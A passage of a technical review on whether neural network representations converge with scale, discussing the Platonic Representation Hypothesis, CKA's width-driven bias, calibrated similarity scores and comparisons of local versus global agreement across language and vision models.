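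Most of the average increase in loss came from the texts with the largest effects. In the median text, changes along the least amplified directions raised the loss no more, or only slightly more, than random changes did.

Ranking directions by amplification also worked poorly when Xu compressed the unembedding. Removing the 20 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random directions. Removing the 20 per cent with the smallest estimated effect on predictions raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal.

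These results are a reason for caution about CKA and other measures based on distance or variance, because two models could have similar scores but differ along directions that strongly affect their predictions. Xu suggests this but did not test it on such measures, and examined only the final hidden state. The problem may not arise in earlier layers, where later layers process the state further.

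The main effect appeared in all ten models, so the study does not establish a trend with model size. A May 2026 version of the paper claimed that, in their late layers, small Pythia models lose geometry aligned with prediction while large ones keep it. The current version has a new title and no longer contains that claim.

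## Whether larger models represent things more alike

Researchers have yet to find a geometric property of single models that changes consistently with size, but models could still become more like one another as they grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical representation of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Images and sentences are like those shadows, and under the hypothesis a capable enough network would learn the same representation of the world from either.

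If the hypothesis is right, the internal geometries of language models converge on a single form as the models get larger. A forecaster could then infer something about a large model's hidden states without knowing its architecture.

### Neighbours shared between images and captions

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The two models' score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. They computed this score for every pair of layers and kept the highest value.

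They plotted this score against each language model's loss, converted to bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers were comparable. (A loss of 2 nats per token is 0.72 bits per byte if the average token is four bytes long.) The score rose roughly linearly as the loss fell. This is one of the few results that link geometry to loss across model families. However, the models with lower loss also tended to be larger, so the plot cannot separate the effects of loss and size.

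The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, or 10 in 1,023. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain. Part of the gap comes from the captions, which omit much of what is in an image. When the researchers summarised detailed captions to different lengths, the longer summaries aligned better with the images.

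The result also depends on how the researchers processed the hidden states. They averaged each caption's states over its tokens, because the last token alone showed no strong alignment. They also clipped the largest coordinates to limit the effect of outlier features.

In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks also shared more neighbours with one another. Sixty of these models were ResNets that differed mainly in their training images, some of them synthetic, so the comparison is better evidence about competence and training data than about size.

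### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

| Proposed cause | Why it would make models more alike |
|---|---|
| More tasks | Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit all of them |
| More capacity | Larger models can get closer to the best representation, if there is one |
| Bias towards simplicity | Networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly |

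The bias towards simplicity matters most for the link between loss and geometry. More tasks and more capacity could make models' predictions more alike, but Nielsen and colleagues' theorem shows that models with nearly equal predictions can still have dissimilar representations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can compute the same function in different ways, and they suggest that the simplicity bias leads training to one of those ways. They compared existing models and did not vary one cause at a time. Wider networks ended up more similar in Nielsen and colleagues' synthetic experiment, which is consistent with the capacity explanation, but the experiment was very small.

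Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. They consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, occurred close together in time. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the dot product of their vectors is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ plus the constant. Suppose that every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same for images and for text, so networks trained on either end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant.

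The constant cancels in the distance between two vectors, so if this argument holds, all distances should match, between near neighbours and across the whole cloud. But real observations are not one-to-one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no image fully conveys. They expect the amount of information shared by two kinds of data to limit how closely representations of them can align.

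### Why wide representations can look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

A measure that compares overall shape can give two unrelated models a high similarity score just because they are wide. Suppose that each model represents three inputs as lists of random numbers. At width 2, the three points form a triangle of arbitrary shape, and the two models' triangles usually look different. At width 1,000, the differences between coordinates average out, and the sides of each triangle typically vary in length by only about 2 per cent. Both triangles are then almost equilateral, so the measure gives a score close to 1.

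The same reasoning gives an approximate formula for CKA. With $n$ inputs and two unrelated models of width $d$, there are $d^2$ pairs of coordinates, one from each model. Each pair has a covariance of zero on average, but in a finite sample its square averages about $1/n$ if every coordinate has variance 1. These squares add up to about $d^2/n$. CKA divides this sum by the corresponding quantity for each model compared with itself, about $d + d^2/n$, which gives

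$$\text{CKA by chance}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

A real relationship between the models does not remove the problem. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever its true value. For 1,024 inputs, as in the test with captions, the approximate scores are:

| Width of both models | CKA, unrelated models | CKA, if the true value is 0.25 | Shared neighbours, unrelated models |
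|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The neighbour score hardly changes because it ignores how far away the neighbours are. In the example with three inputs, each point has two candidates for its nearest neighbour. Tiny differences in distance decide which one is nearest, and two unrelated models agree half the time at any width. In general, the chance score for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs is $k/(n-1)$.

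These figures assume coordinates that vary independently and equally. In real models a few directions often dominate, so the inflation may be smaller than the width suggests. Gröger and colleagues checked for this inflation in trained vision models by comparing networks of different widths on the same 1,024 images. The score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88).

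Searching over pairs of layers for the highest score adds a second bias, because deeper models have more pairs to search. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have about 1,000. If all the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the highest of 100 would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 would average 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores are not independent, which makes the real bias smaller but does not remove it.

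### Calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by measuring what chance would produce for the same two models. They keep the hidden states as they are but shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random caption as its partner. This leaves the width and shape of each cloud unchanged and destroys any relationship between them. They repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and take the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed as a threshold, $\tau$. A raw score $s$ above the threshold becomes

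$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

and anything lower becomes zero. When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they repeat the whole search for every shuffle, using the same shuffled order for every layer.

In the last row of the table, unrelated models score 0.80 and models with a true CKA of 0.25 score 0.85. If the threshold is close to 0.80, the calibrated score is $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$, which recovers the true value. Calibration matters much less for shared neighbours, where a threshold of 0.02 would change a raw score of 0.16 to 0.14.

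They then repeated the comparison of images and captions with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how closely similarity tracked the language model's capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | Whole arrangement | 0.65 | −0.01 |
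| Procrustes | Whole arrangement, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | Local neighbourhoods | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | Wider neighbourhoods | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global trend largely disappears, while the local one is almost unchanged. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both global and local measures, but there is no clear evidence that global similarity grows as models improve. The correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are consistent with a weak global trend, and the 204 pairs include only 12 language models, from three families released in 2022 and 2023. A comparison of video models with the same language-model families gave a similar result, although only the larger video models showed a clear local trend.

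This challenge weakens the original experiment less than it might seem, because Huh and colleagues' main measure was already the local one. They reported only a very weak trend with CKA, and a clearer one when they considered fewer neighbours. Gröger and colleagues describe their own version, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, as a refinement. It holds that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not necessarily on the overall arrangement. If the overall arrangements matched perfectly, the neighbours would match too, but the reverse does not follow.

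Gröger and colleagues also conclude that the distances between neighbours do not agree across models. They used a version of CKA that weights two points at distance $r$ by $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the calibrated scores fell to about zero, and most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. This test may have been too strict to detect agreement. If a point's nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, that neighbour gets a weight of about 0.000004, so the score would depend almost entirely on comparing each point with itself. At $\sigma = 0.5$, agreement between models was above chance, though it levelled off among the more capable ones. The evidence against shared local distances is therefore weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours.

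Even if the alignment is real, networks may not be converging on a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It objects that Huh and colleagues formally define the underlying reality as a sequence of events, which is not the kind of thing a representation could converge to.

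*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the further problem that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. If two networks respond in the same way to cows and to horses seen in the dark, their states match, but those states could represent either "cow" or "cow or dark horse". Calibration can show that the agreement exceeds chance, but not which of these the states represent.

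### Growth with size and agreement within a pair

Wu and Khosla's finding that language models agree much more on the overall arrangement of sentences than on local neighbourhoods seems to contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis. Their neighbourhood-weighted comparison measures both on the same scale. In each model, they ranked all pairs of sentences by distance and calculated

$$r_W=\frac{\sum W_{ij}\,u_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,u_{ij}^2\;\sum W_{ij}\,v_{ij}^2}}$$

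where $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are the ranks of sentences $i$ and $j$ in the two models, minus their weighted averages. The weight $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one model, and 0 otherwise. Widening the neighbourhood brings in more pairs until every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary global correlation.

The local figure of about 0.10 came from neighbourhoods that each contained 0.5 per cent of the sentences. Agreement rose to 0.31 when each contained 20 per cent, still well below the global 0.53. The global figure is unlikely to be an effect of width, because Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of this kind of rank correlation stays near zero as models get wider. A search over layers could not have inflated it either, because Wu and Khosla's main analysis used one fixed layer per model.

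The two studies are compatible because Gröger and colleagues examined which kind of agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla examined which kind is higher within a given pair of models. Suppose two small models have a local agreement of 0.05 and a global agreement of 0.50, and two large models have 0.12 and 0.50. Global agreement is higher than local agreement in both pairs, but only local agreement grows from the small pair to the large one.

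The local measures also differ. If two models give a sentence the same three neighbours but rank them in opposite orders, the correlation between their rankings is −1. Two models can therefore score low on Wu and Khosla's measure and still agree substantially about which sentences are neighbours. Wu and Khosla also compared language models reading the same text, whereas Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models.

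### What a shared arrangement leaves open

If two models arranged inputs alike, researchers could apply some of what they learn about one model to the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) presents methods for translating between independently trained networks. One method describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs that both networks have processed. These angles are the same in both networks if one network's states are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's, so a component that uses the angles from one network can work with the other without retraining. Agreement on neighbours alone gives a weaker guarantee, because two networks can have the same neighbours but different angles.

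Two models could have identical distances between inputs and still use different features. Suppose both models place four inputs at the corners of a square centred on zero. One might have four features, each pointing to a different corner. The other might have only two, each of which can be positive or negative, and their four combinations give the same corners. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) likewise treats the Platonic hypothesis and the assumption of sparse features as separate. Evidence that two models arrange inputs alike therefore does not show that a sparse autoencoder would find the same dictionary in both.

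Similarity scores can also be high when the measured agreement depends little on a distinction that matters. Wu and Khosla tested this by giving one model the original sentences and the other an altered version. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely reduced agreement. Reversing the order of events had little effect either, so agreement on these sentences rested largely on the words they shared. These are the cases where agreement changed more, with paraphrases for comparison:

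| Change to one model's sentences | Agreement with original sentences | Agreement after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Paraphrasing had a small effect, while word order and negation had large effects, which suggests that the models share more than a response to individual words. But agreement was still 0.31 when both models received the same lists of invented words, so some of the similarity must come from properties other than meaning, perhaps including the length or spelling of the input.

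These scores also do not compare the computations that produce the hidden states. Two models could place a sentence among the same neighbours even if they used different attention heads to work out who advised whom. A researcher who had traced that circuit in one model would still have to look for it in the other.
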